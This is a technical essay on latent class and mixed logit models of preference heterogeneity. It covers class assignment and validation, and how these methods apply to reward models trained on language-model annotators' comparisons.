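If one class values accuracy and the other values length, a two-class model cannot estimate a strong taste for both in anyone, whatever that person chooses. Each person's estimated tastes must lie on the line segment between the two classes, and adding a third class widens that segment to a triangle. In general, people's tastes can differ in at most $C-1$ independent directions with $C$ classes, while a mixed logit with a full covariance matrix allows as many directions as there are coefficients.

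### Random coefficients within classes

The mixture of normals that Rossi, Allenby and McCulloch estimated by hierarchical Bayes combines the two models, because tastes vary continuously within each class. The probability of a person's choices is

$$P_n = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \int K_n(\beta)\,\phi(\beta \mid b_c, W_c)\,d\beta,$$

where $b_c$ and $W_c$ are the mean and covariance matrix of tastes in class $c$. If every $W_c$ is zero, this is a latent class model, and if $C = 1$ it is a normal mixed logit. Researchers can also fit it by simulated likelihood, with separate draws for each class. *Greene and Hensher's* own extension of their latent class model, *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* (2013), applies it to Australian freight transport.

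The combined model needs many parameters. With seven attributes and two classes, it has 29 if the coefficients are independent within classes and 71 if they can be correlated. It also has the practical problems of both models, since the search for the maximum likelihood can stop at a local maximum and every evaluation of the likelihood has simulation error.

Keane and Wasi tested whether the extra flexibility is worthwhile. An early version of *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) compares five models on ten datasets. BIC was lowest for the generalised multinomial logit in four datasets, for the mixture of normals in three and for the scaled logit in three. It was never lowest for the two most popular models, the latent class model and the normal mixed logit. The published version adds a mixed logit that restricts the signs of some coefficients.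 It finds that no model dominates, but that the sign-restricted logit, the generalised multinomial logit and the mixture of normals usually beat the two popular models.

Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, examined three datasets more closely. Two are surveys about pizza delivery, with 8 and 16 attributes. The third records 4,123 shopping trips on which 129 households in Wisconsin bought frozen pizza. A lower BIC is better, as is a log-likelihood closer to zero.

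| Model | Survey, 8 attributes (BIC) | Survey, 16 attributes (BIC) | Frozen pizza (log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of normals | 2,919 | **11,527** | **−10,802** |
| Generalised multinomial logit | **2,886** | 11,639 | −11,017 |
| Normal mixed logit | 2,933 | 12,081 | −11,048 |
| Latent classes | 3,115 | 12,118 | −12,116 |
| Scaled logit | 3,233 | 13,372 | −11,930 |
| Logit | 3,378 | 13,641 | −13,602 |

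The mixture of normals also had the lowest BIC for frozen pizza. The latent class model had a higher BIC than the normal mixed logit in all three datasets, but one of these results depends on the sample size used to calculate BIC. Keane and Wasi used the number of choices. In the survey with 16 attributes, the six-class model had a log-likelihood about 300 points higher than the normal mixed logit but used 69 more parameters. Using the number of people, 328, would give the six-class model a BIC of about 11,770, compared with 11,970 for the normal mixed logit. The mixture of normals would still have the lowest BIC.

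BIC selected four, six and five classes for the plain latent class model, but two, three and two for the mixture of normals, which lets tastes vary within a class. Some of the plain model's classes therefore probably described continuous variation, as in the simulations.

In the larger survey, the normal mixed logit fit worse than the generalised model and the mixture mainly because of 144 of the 328 people. Of these, 113 followed one attribute in every choice, such as always taking the cheaper pizza, and the other 31 seemed to choose at random. The 144 accounted for 91% of the generalised model's advantage in BIC over the normal mixed logit, and for slightly more than all of the mixture's advantage. For the other 184 people, a single normal distribution was about as good.

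In the frozen pizza data, most households disliked vegetarian pizza but a minority preferred it. Only the mixture of normals produced two separate peaks in the distribution of tastes. A model with a random scale can't easily represent a second group with the opposite taste.

### What each purpose requires

A better fit may do little to improve predictions of what new people will choose. *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) uses theoretical arguments and two case studies to show that neither mixed logit nor latent class models improved forecasts of choices or market shares, except when researchers used people's past choices to update the estimates of those people's tastes before predicting their next choices.

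Two case studies are not enough to settle the choice for large changes, such as closing a train line, where a pooled logit's rigid substitution pattern can cause large errors. The New Zealand models' predictions of how many drivers would leave a slower two-lane road differed by a factor of three. When a decision depends on the effect of such a change, a researcher should predict it with both kinds of model and, if possible, test the predictions on data from a similar change.

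Valuation depends more on the choice of mixing distribution. *Convex Latent Effect Logit Model via Sparse and Low-rank Decomposition* (2021) cites three studies in which this choice profoundly affected welfare analysis, which measures gains and losses in money.

Average willingness to pay may not be finite when the price coefficient is continuous, but with a few classes it is finite unless a class has a price coefficient of zero. A small class that is insensitive to price can still dominate the average. In New Zealand, 27% of the drivers contribute 55% of the average value of time on the two-lane road. Dividing the average time coefficient by the average cost coefficient gives these drivers less weight, and the result is NZ$2.58 instead of NZ$3.58. The higher figure averages the individual values, so it is the relevant one for mean willingness to pay. Because the estimates vary so much, a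 valuation should report at least one continuous model alongside the classes and check whether the spread was estimated or fixed in advance.

A company that wants to target individuals needs accurate estimates for people with unusual tastes, which favours a continuous distribution or random coefficients within classes. The limited range of class-based estimates matters most when the company counts customers whose estimated tastes fall beyond a threshold, such as those who barely respond to price. If the company only needs a few versions of a product, the average tastes of each segment may be enough.

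Even for finding segments, a plain latent class model is not always best. Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin (2025), in *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit*, simulated populations with different numbers of segments. The latent class model identified segments best only when there were two. When tastes differed more, grouping people by their individual coefficient estimates, from either the latent class model or the latent class mixed logit, worked better than using the predicted classes.

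Classes are most useful for description, because a table of three or four sets of coefficients is easier to understand than a covariance matrix. The table can still mislead. In the pizza survey with 16 attributes, the largest class contained 51% of people and had small coefficients on everything. These people may have found the survey too complicated and answered carelessly. But people in each of the other five classes cared strongly about a particular attribute, so the model may have put everyone else together. Keane and Wasi point out that the survey data would be reliable in that case.

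Classes also hide tastes that do not follow the main division. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, give the example of patients choosing between treatments. Suppose patients differ most in their sensitivity to cost, and some in both the cost-sensitive and cost-insensitive groups ignore side effects. A two-class model divides patients by cost sensitivity, so both classes appear to care moderately about side effects and nobody appears to ignore them.

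A discrete mixture avoids this by giving each attribute its own set of possible coefficients and allowing every combination, as Vij and Krueger's grid does. Seven attributes with two values each give 128 combinations but need only 21 parameters (14 coefficients and seven shares), compared with 23 for three ordinary classes. The basic version assumes that tastes for different attributes are independent. Hancock and Buckell add parameters that make particular combinations more common, so their model can approach either independence or ordinary classes. It fitted substantially better than latent class models in two surveys on smoking.

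## Assigning people to classes and testing whether the classes are real

A latent class model gives each person a membership probability for every class. Researchers often then assign each person to the most likely class, to count each class's members or compare the classes on other variables. It then matters whether the classes match real groups and whether each person is in the right class. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

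Suppose there are two equally large groups of annotators. When choosing between a longer and a shorter answer, annotators in the first group pick the longer one with probability 0.8, and those in the second with probability 0.3. If each annotator chooses three times and the sample is large enough, a two-class model recovers both probabilities almost exactly. But assigning each annotator to the more likely class still puts 16% of them in the wrong one, however large the sample is.

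Now suppose that annotators don't form groups, and that their probabilities of picking A are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each annotator chooses 50 times. A two-class model fitted to these choices has one class that picks A about 25% of the time and another that does so about 75% of the time. About 90% of annotators get a membership probability above 99% for one of the two classes, even though the population has no distinct groups.

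### How often the likelier class is wrong

The groups in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. If the researcher knows these numbers and sees one choice per person, the rule puts everyone who picked A in class 1 and everyone who picked B in class 2. This misclassifies 20% of class 1 and 30% of class 2, or 25% of people overall. With five choices, people with at least three A's go to class 1, and the rule misclassifies 6% of class 1 and 16% of class 2, or 11% overall. With twenty choices, the cutoff is twelve A's and the overall error rate is below 1%.

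If class 1 instead holds only 10% of people, picking A once raises someone's probability of belonging to it from 10% to 23%, so the rule puts everybody in class 2. Only 10% of people are in the wrong class, but they are all the members of class 1.

| Choices per person | Equal classes: people in the wrong class | 10% class: people in the wrong class | 10% class: members missed | 10% class: assigned people who don't belong |
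|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 100% | – |
| 5 | 11% | 5% | 26% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3% | 1% |

With five choices, the rule assigns 10.1% of people to the small class, almost exactly its true share, but more than a quarter of those people belong to the other class. Researchers should therefore report the error rate for each class as well as the overall rate.

In real data nobody knows the true classes, but the membership probabilities can be used to estimate how often people are assigned to the wrong one. If someone's largest membership probability is 0.8, assigning them to that class has a 20% chance of being wrong. Averaging this chance over people estimates the overall error rate, provided the model is correct. In the population without groups, the same calculation would give a tiny error rate even though there are no true classes.

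### Entropy as a summary of certainty

Many studies summarise certainty by rescaling $E$, the entropy of the membership probabilities that some criteria for choosing the number of classes also use:

$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{N\ln C}.$$

The index is 1 when every membership is certain and 0 when everyone is equally likely to belong to each of the $C$ classes. Researchers often call it "entropy", which is confusing because a higher value means less entropy. For the two equal classes, the index is 0.19 after one choice, 0.62 after five and 0.97 after twenty.

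These values are hard to compare with those for classes of unequal size. When one class holds 10% of people, the index is already 0.53 before anyone has made a choice, because guessing the large class is usually right. After one choice it is 0.60, almost as high as for equal classes after five choices, even though the rule still assigns every member of the small class to the large one.

The index is about 0.96 even in the population whose tastes range evenly from 0 to 1, so a high value does not show that the classes are real either.

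### Treating assigned classes as facts

After assigning people to classes, researchers often relate the classes to variables outside the model, such as age, occupation or health. *Analysis of the 24-Hour Activity Cycle* (2023) describes this as the most common next step in the literature. It warns that this step can produce biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals because it treats the assigned class as if it were measured without error.

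Suppose 60% of the annotators in class 1 are programmers, compared with 20% in class 2. If annotators are assigned to classes after five choices each, some are put in the wrong class, so the shares of programmers appear to be 54% and 23%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 32, and after only one choice each it would be 20. Adding more annotators narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centred on a difference that is too small.

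Vermunt (2010), in *Latent Class Modeling with Covariates*, credits Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars with demonstrating this underestimate in 2004 and presents two improved corrections. Both use the probability, calculated from the fitted model, that a member of one class is assigned to another.

The BCH correction, named after its three authors, reweights people to undo the expected mistakes. In the example, the rule assigns 94% of class 1 and 84% of class 2 correctly. The weights come from putting the four assignment probabilities in a matrix, with a row for each true class, and inverting it. Someone assigned to class 1 counts as 1.07 people in class 1 and −0.07 in class 2, while someone assigned to class 2 counts as −0.21 and 1.21. The negative weights subtract the people whom the rule is expected to have put in the wrong class. Recalculating the shares of programmers with these weights gives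 60% and 20% again.

The maximum likelihood (ML) correction treats the assigned class as a noisy measurement of the true one, with known error rates, and fits a small latent class model to that measurement and the outside variable. A two-step method holds the tastes of the classes fixed and estimates the relationship with the outside variable from everyone's original choices, without assigning anyone to a class. A one-step method estimates everything together, so the outside variable also influences what the classes are. A researcher who wants to know whether programmers have different tastes may not want occupation to help define the classes.

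*StepMix* (Morin, Legault and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on simulated people from three equal classes. Each person gave six yes-or-no answers, and the answers were 70%, 80% or 90% likely to match the typical answer for the person's class. The table gives average estimates of an outside variable's mean in one class, where the true mean was 1.

| Match with class | People | Assigned class as fact | BCH | ML | Two-step | One-step |
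|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Quadrupling the sample barely helped the uncorrected method. The corrections also performed poorly when classes overlapped heavily and the sample was small, because the error rates were then badly estimated. Morin and colleagues generally prefer the two-step method to the corrections, but in these simulations the ML correction did at least as well. The corrections have an advantage when choices are confidential, because the data owner can share class weights without sharing the choices.

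Collecting more answers from each person reduces the problem. *Three-step estimation of latent Markov models with covariates* (2014) simulated people who move between classes over time and found that the bias became negligible as the number of response variables grew.

Both corrections are in current use. Rafe and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used BCH to compare nine concerns about driving safety across classes of people with different views of AI risk. Both corrections assume that the outside variable is unrelated, within a class, to the answers that defined the class. If older annotators choose longer answers more often than younger ones in the same class, the correction will be wrong. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) checked this assumption by comparing the answers observed in each age band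 with those the model implied.

### Refitting from new starts and on split samples

The first step in checking whether the classes are real is to refit the model from many starting values. Solutions with almost equal log-likelihoods can still sort people differently, so the assignments should be compared as well as the fit. The adjusted Rand index compares assignments without matching class labels. It counts how often two solutions agree on whether a pair of people belongs together, then rescales the count so that identical solutions score 1 and chance agreement averages 0. The index falls quickly as errors increase. With two equal classes and five choices per person, 89% of people are in the right class, but the index between assigned and true classes is only 0.61.

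If refitting from new starting values gives the same solution, the researcher can split the people into random halves and fit the model to each half separately. The researcher must then match the classes across halves, usually by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance between coefficients. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds this pairing without trying every one.

Similar coefficients are a good sign, but with many classes the best pairing can produce fairly similar coefficients even when the classes are mostly noise. A stricter check is to classify everyone with the model from each half and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of assignments. A low value can mean that the class tastes are unstable or that people made too few choices to be classified reliably. The membership probabilities help distinguish the two, because many of them will be far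 from 0 and 1 if people made too few choices.

Stable classes can still be artificial. In the population with no groups, a large enough sample will give classes at about 25% and 75% in both halves, and the assignments will agree almost perfectly, because the models fitted to the two halves divide the same smooth distribution in the same place.

### Predicting people left out

Predicting people left out of the estimation can reveal this, if the class model is compared with one that has a continuous distribution of tastes. Held-out likelihood can also be used to choose the number of classes, but comparing two classes with three does not test whether there are classes at all. In the population without groups, the correct continuous model has a log-likelihood about 2 points higher per left-out person than the two-class model, which predicts far too few people with tastes near the middle or the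 extremes. If a continuous model predicts as well as the classes do, the data provide no evidence of separate groups.

The choice of which data to leave out also determines what a test can show. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items, including jokes, cities and people in moral dilemmas. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking of the items, and tested it on pairs for which they had left out every choice. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model.

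This is evidence against a single Bradley-Terry ranking, but weaker evidence for the particular rankings in the mixture. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns and that their rankings lack independent validation. For human annotators, a new task could provide that validation. A class that appears to dislike long answers should also choose shorter ones on different prompts and topics.

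### Simulating data and trying to recover it

The most demanding test asks whether the whole procedure would find the classes if they existed:

1. Draw a class for each simulated person, using the estimated shares.
2. Simulate the person's choices from that class's coefficients, with the same options and the same number of choices as in the real data.
3. Repeat the full analysis, including the random starts and the choice of the number of classes.
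4. Compare the new coefficients, shares and assignments with the ones used to create the data.

Repeating this many times shows which classes the procedure can recover at the actual sample size. Simulating from a continuous model fitted to the same data is equally important. If the procedure also reports three classes in those simulated data, finding three in the real data is weak evidence that the classes exist. Andrews and colleagues' simulations of populations with a single component show that this is a real risk.

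Chawla and colleagues tested how well their mixture recovered one, two, three or five true rankings. They varied the correlation between the rankings' scores from 0 to 0.8 and the average share of choices made by coin toss from 5% to 90%. In the examples they show in detail, true and estimated scores had a correlation of 1.00 with one ranking and 0.95 with five. With five, most of the error was in the rankings with the smallest shares.

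Recovery failed when there were many rankings and their scores were highly correlated. It also failed when coin tosses dominated, whatever the number of rankings. According to the main text, recovery is faithful for up to four rankings across noise levels, but the study did not test four, and the failure under heavy noise appears in the appendix.

These limits affect how far the fits to real choices can be trusted. For DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.89 out of a possible five. This number measures how evenly the shares are divided among the rankings, and five equal shares would give exactly five. The fit is therefore at the end of the range where recovery was weakest. The study also cannot test the assignment of people to classes, because its statistical model draws a new ranking for every comparison instead of giving each chooser a lasting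 one.

Nowak (2026) tested recovery on a much larger scale with *AllotNet*, a choice model for judgements about who should receive scarce humanitarian aid. The model has eight sets of taste coefficients over seven ethical criteria, and a small neural network, called a gate, assigns each person a weight on each set. Nowak simulated about 98 million usable choices from a population with eight hidden segments and kept the segments out of training.

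The model ranked the seven criteria correctly for the population as a whole, and the cosine between its average weights and the true ones was 0.997. Assigning sessions to segments was harder. Across 4,479,696 sessions, the adjusted Rand index was 0.671. Purity, the share of sessions whose true segment is the most common one in their estimated class, was 0.835, so about 740,000 sessions were misassigned. Most of the confusion was between two pairs of segments.

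The test for segments required an adjusted Rand index of only 0.25, which a model with two equal classes would reach even with a quarter of people in the wrong class. Part of the error probably comes from how AllotNet assigns people. The gate uses context such as country, assigned role and response speed, but not which options the person chose. Sessions averaged about 18 responses, so updating the gate's probabilities with each person's choices would probably have placed more people correctly. All the training runs used a single random seed, so the results don't show whether other starts would find the same segments.

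A procedure that succeeds on planted data can recover the kind of structure the researcher planted, but real people may not have that structure. Nowak acknowledges this and notes that the test favoured AllotNet, because the simulated people weighed the criteria linearly and came from eight segments, as the model assumes. The planted differences were also strong enough to find with 98 million choices. For the real study, Nowak expects several thousand comparisons in each part of the sample and plans to compare AllotNet with a hierarchical Bayes mixed logit.

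A more informative simulation would match the real sample's size, make the segments less distinct, and let tastes vary within them. It should also include populations with no segments, to test whether the procedure reports segments where none exist.

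## Applying these methods to the annotators of language models

Most reward models end in a logit. In the usual design, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a neural network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features, and the last layer combines them with weights $\eta$ into the score $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. If the developer freezes the network and fits only the last layer, training is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. The features then act as attributes and the weights as taste coefficients, so a developer can fit latent classes or a continuous distribution of tastes with the formulas already given, though the data and the number of coefficients differ.

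### From surveys to annotators

| | Typical choice survey | Annotator data |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Chosen by the researcher, such as price or travel time | Learned by a network, without names |
| Coefficients per class | About a dozen | 768 to 12,288 |
| Choices per person | 10 to 20 | Often fewer than five, sometimes thousands |
| Options | Fixed by an experimental design | Answers to prompts that annotators may write themselves |
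| Common unit | Money | None |

The range of coefficients comes from Liu and colleagues' list of feature dimensions, which covers models from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3. A developer can't read a class's tastes from thousands of unnamed weights, or notice that one of them has an implausible sign. The developer has to describe the class by the choices its members are predicted to make, such as how often they would pick the longer of two equally accurate answers.

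The number of comparisons per person varies widely between datasets. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, used two datasets near the extremes. From PRISM they kept 1,286 participants, with fewer than four comparisons each for fitting. From a dataset of Reddit post summaries they kept 40 workers, who had labelled about 4,000 pairs each. PRISM covers many people but has little data on each. The Reddit data would support a separate model for each worker, but a class with 5% of the population would have only two members among the 40.

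PRISM's participants also held live conversations with the language models, so their tastes may be related to what they asked. If programmers mostly ask about code, a two-class model may separate code from other topics when the developer wanted to separate programmers from other people.

The lack of a price matters most when a developer wants to combine several classes into one language model. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever class is worst off. Suppose two versions of a language model, P and Q, earn these average rewards:

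| | Version P | Version Q |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 2 |

The worst-off class gets 1 under P and 1.5 under Q, so this rule picks Q. But rewards have no natural zero, so we could equally add 5 to all of class 2's rewards. The worst-off class would then get 3 under P and 1.5 under Q, and the rule would pick P. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, where a class's regret is the best reward it could get minus the reward it does get. The largest regret is 1 under P and 1.5 under Q, whatever constant we add, so their rule picks P. Regret still depends on the unit. If class 2 chose twice as consistently, its rewards would double, its regret under P would rise to 2, and the rule would switch to Q. In a survey, the researcher could convert both classes' utilities to money before comparing them.

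### Two, three and five classes

Aouad and colleagues tested how many classes annotator data can support. They drew 4,000 simulated users, with replacement, from their 200 simulated people, and gave each user five comparisons. They fitted models with two, three and five classes using an EM algorithm adapted from MaxMin-RLHF. Each class had 2,880 coefficients, one for each feature. They then averaged the coefficients across classes and compared the result with the true average taste. The two-class model came closer to the true average than a pooled model did, but the three- and five-class models were less accurate than the two-class model.

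| Classes | Coefficients | Comparisons per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,880 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 5,760 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8,640 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14,400 | 1.4 |

By contrast, Greene and Hensher's three-class model of New Zealand drivers had about 190 choices per parameter. (Aouad and colleagues also quote results for a training size of 200,000, which does not match 4,000 users with five comparisons each. At that size, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger.)

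They offer two explanations for the decline. Dividing the users into more groups leaves less data for each, which makes the estimates noisier. Alternatively, the EM algorithm may have stopped at poor solutions. The training likelihoods could help separate these explanations. A lower likelihood with three classes than with two would mean that the search had failed, while a higher likelihood but a worse average taste would suggest noise.

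The search had weaknesses that a choice modeller would want to fix. Each class started at the pooled estimate plus a random step that averaged about one in length. Aouad and colleagues also averaged their results over 20 runs instead of keeping the best of many starts.

The algorithm also assigns each user entirely to the best-fitting class, without weighting by membership probabilities. This can produce separate classes even when annotators have the same tastes. Suppose every annotator chooses between a longer and a shorter answer by tossing a coin, in each of five comparisons. The algorithm can put everyone who picked the longer answer at least three times in one class, and everyone else in another. The first class then picked the longer answer about 69% of the time and the second about 31%, so refitting the classes and reassigning the annotators changes nothing, however large the sample.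 Weighting by membership probabilities would move both rates back towards 50% in a large sample.

Averaging the classes cancels much of this exaggeration if the weights are right. The paper's text weights each class by its number of users, but the printed algorithm weights all classes equally. If the experiment used the printed algorithm, a class with a handful of users and very noisy coefficients would have counted as much as a class with thousands. Small classes are also more likely with five classes than with two.

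The simulated people had 200 different sets of tastes, so no small number of classes was the true number. The experiment measured how many classes were useful for estimating the average. A developer who wanted to predict individual users' choices, or who had 50 comparisons from each user, might find a different number useful.

### Information criteria with neural utilities

With 2,880 features, a second class adds 2,881 parameters. In Aouad and colleagues' data, the log-likelihood would therefore have to rise by 2,881 points to justify a second class under AIC. Under BIC, it would have to rise by 11,948 points if $N$ counts the 4,000 users and 14,266 if $N$ counts the 20,000 comparisons. A model that gives each option a probability of one half has a log-likelihood of $-20{,}000 \times \ln 2 = -13{,}863$, and no model can score above zero, so a second class could add at most 13,863 points.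 If $N$ counts comparisons, BIC would therefore favor a single class even if the two-class model predicted every choice perfectly.

These penalties assume that each parameter fits about the same amount of noise. That is reasonable when there are many observations per parameter and the likelihood has a single, smooth peak. Here the number of parameters is a poor measure of how flexibly the model fits. Developers often stop training before the likelihood reaches its maximum, or penalise large weights, both of which keep many coefficients near their starting values. If the developer trains the whole network, different weights can also give identical scores, as when two hidden units are swapped. When coefficients outnumber comparisons, some set of weights can usually predict every choice correctly, so the likelihood has no maximum.

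For a single logit on frozen features, statisticians can replace the number of parameters with an effective number. If training adds the penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\eta\rVert^2$ to the negative log-likelihood, the effective number is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the estimate. A direction in which the comparisons are informative has a large $\lambda_j$ and counts as nearly one parameter, while a direction in which they reveal almost nothing counts as nearly zero. This does not solve the special problems of testing for an extra class.

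Bose and colleagues instead used cross-validation to choose the size of their model, trying values between 2 and 50 on validation data. For annotators, a sound design is to divide the people into three groups. The developer fits every candidate model to the first group, uses the second to choose the number of classes, and reports results on the third. For each person in the last two groups, the developer uses a few comparisons to estimate the membership probabilities and the rest to test the prediction.

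The score should be the log-likelihood, or at least include it. Most papers on reward models report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher reward. Accuracy treats a prediction of 51% and one of 99% as equally good, so it does not penalise overconfident predictions about annotators with few comparisons. Frozen features make the repeated fitting practical, because each fit trains only the last layer.

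### How published mixture models choose their classes

Users of MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm have to choose the number of classes and the starting values. PAL, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces classes with prototypes. As Bose and colleagues describe it, each prototype is a point in the space of features, and each person has an ideal point that is a weighted average of the prototypes. Answers score better the closer they lie to the ideal point. A person can therefore be 70% one type and 30% another, whereas in a latent class model such weights express only uncertainty about which class the person belongs to.

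Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture without knowing who made each comparison. Their model has $K$ reward functions, called heads, and a small network, the router, that chooses their weights from the prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

This resembles a latent class model with a membership logit, except that the prompt, rather than the person's age or occupation, predicts class membership, and the class is drawn separately for each comparison.

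| Model | How many classes | Starts | Test on unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm, as run by Aouad and colleagues | 2, 3 and 5, all reported | Average of 20 runs | No, compared with the true average taste |
| PAL, as run by Bose and colleagues | Cross-validation, from 2 to 50 | Average of 20 random splits of the data | Yes |
| MiCRo | 5 and 10, with alternatives compared on test data | No restarts described | No, tested on another dataset |

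The simulations with planted groups, such as Chidambaram and colleagues' three personalities and AllotNet's eight segments, do not address how many classes to use.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, in which each answer has ratings on several attributes, such as clarity or creativity. They turned the ratings on each attribute into comparisons, preferring the higher-rated answer, and removed from the training data any pairs in which the same answer was rated higher on every attribute. The heads therefore have to distinguish rating criteria rather than groups of people. They trained ten heads on RPR and five on HelpSteer2, on top of a frozen reward model with three billion parameters.

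Shen and colleagues call overestimating $K$ "relatively benign", because performance stays stable and redundant heads tend to get low weights. Their results suggest considerable redundancy. On RPR, three of the ten heads agree with 91% to 100% of the comparisons about clarity but only 19% to 33% of those about creativity. Six others have the opposite pattern, with 9% to 38% for clarity and 71% to 90% for creativity. The tenth lies between them. On HelpSteer2, three of the five heads resemble each other, and so do the other two. The ten heads therefore look more like three classes, and the five more like two. Redundant heads do little harm to predictions, but they would mislead a developer who read each head as a separate kind of preference.

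The weights also do not estimate class shares, because training includes a penalty that pushes the router towards equal weights. The penalty is there to stop one head from dominating, but it also preserves classes that ought to vanish.

| Training data | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
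| Preference-700K | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The table gives accuracy on the RPR test set, averaged over nine attributes. When all the models train on RPR, MiCRo leads the single reward model by 16 points. A single model trained on either of the other datasets does much better on the same test, and MiCRo's lead shrinks to four points for one dataset and one point for the other. Much of the 16-point advantage therefore comes from training the single model on comparisons selected for their conflicting labels. MiCRo's router also receives a written description of the relevant criterion, after training on 50 such examples per attribute, while the other two models use only the comparisons.

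Shen and colleagues call the tests on a different dataset an unseen-user setting. The tests check whether the router works with new prompts and criteria, but they can't measure how well the heads would describe a new annotator, because HelpSteer2's ratings and RPR's criteria do not identify users.

When Shen and colleagues repeated the RPR experiment with a larger base model, the fixed-weight mixture fell from 78% to 61%, slightly below the single reward model. The fit may have stopped at a poor local maximum, which restarts might have revealed. Shen and colleagues treat this mixture as a version of MaxMin-RLHF, but it ignores who made each comparison, while MaxMin-RLHF assigns all of a person's comparisons to the same class. The mixture's results are therefore weak evidence about MaxMin-RLHF.

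Their theoretical argument for mixtures is also weaker than it looks. They prove that the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model is at least

$$2\rho K\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar p_k(x))\big] + H.$$

Here $\rho$ is a lower bound on every group's share, $\bar p_k(x)$ is group $k$'s average probability of picking the first answer, and $H$ is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which group made each comparison. But they assume that both answers are independent draws from the same language model. The order of the answers is then arbitrary, so every group picks the first one half the time on average, and the variance is zero. Even if the answers came from different sources, a mixture that had to guess the group could not reduce the uncertainty to $H$, because the gain comes from learning something about who is choosing.

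### Low-rank models as mixed logits

LoRe avoids the unmanageable covariance matrix that a mixed logit would need for thousands of features by assuming that people differ in only a few directions. It learns $B$ basis reward functions and gives each person a weight on each. With linear functions of frozen features, person $n$'s taste coefficients are

$$\beta_n = A^\top w_n, \qquad w_{nb} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_b w_{nb} = 1,$$

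where $A$ has one row of 4,096 coefficients for each basis function. If the weights vary across people with covariance matrix $W$, the taste coefficients have covariance $A^\top W A$. With five basis functions, this needs 20,480 coefficients in $A$ and a 5 × 5 matrix $W$.

Five latent classes would need a matrix of the same size, with one class in each row. In a latent class model, each person's tastes match one row exactly, while in LoRe they can lie anywhere between the rows. LoRe's estimates for individuals therefore have the same limits as individual estimates from latent classes. For example, since weights cannot be negative, a basis function that favours long answers does not help to describe someone who dislikes them.

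Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose nearly the same model but let the weights take any value. They train the whole network together with the weights, so that it learns a small number $d$ of reward features on which people differ. They suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use, but the comparisons do not directly support this, because all the scores stay the same if we mix the features with any invertible matrix and adjust everyone's weights to compensate. The data can therefore identify the set of directions in which people differ, but not which directions correspond to separate criteria.

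Neither model is a complete mixed logit, because both fit each training annotator's weights as separate parameters instead of estimating a distribution of tastes. Choice modellers call these parameters fixed effects. In *Functional effects models*, Salvadé and Hillel (2025) warn that the main weakness of fixed effects is the incidental parameters problem, in which the estimates stay wrong when there are few choices per person, however many people the sample contains. A mixed logit avoids this by averaging over each person's possible tastes.

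Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled Bradley-Terry model, PAL, and variational preference learning (VPL), in which a network converts a person's comparisons into a vector of 512 numbers. All four used the same frozen features. The table gives accuracy for annotators who were left out of the main training and supplied only a few comparisons each.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new annotator | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
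|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 3.9 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The standard deviations across 20 random splits were between 1.0 and 1.3 points. In PersonalLLM, each of the 1,000 new users was a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with weights that add up to one. LoRe makes exactly this assumption, so it had an advantage on this dataset. Each user in this version also had almost all the weight on a single model, so the population was close to ten latent classes.

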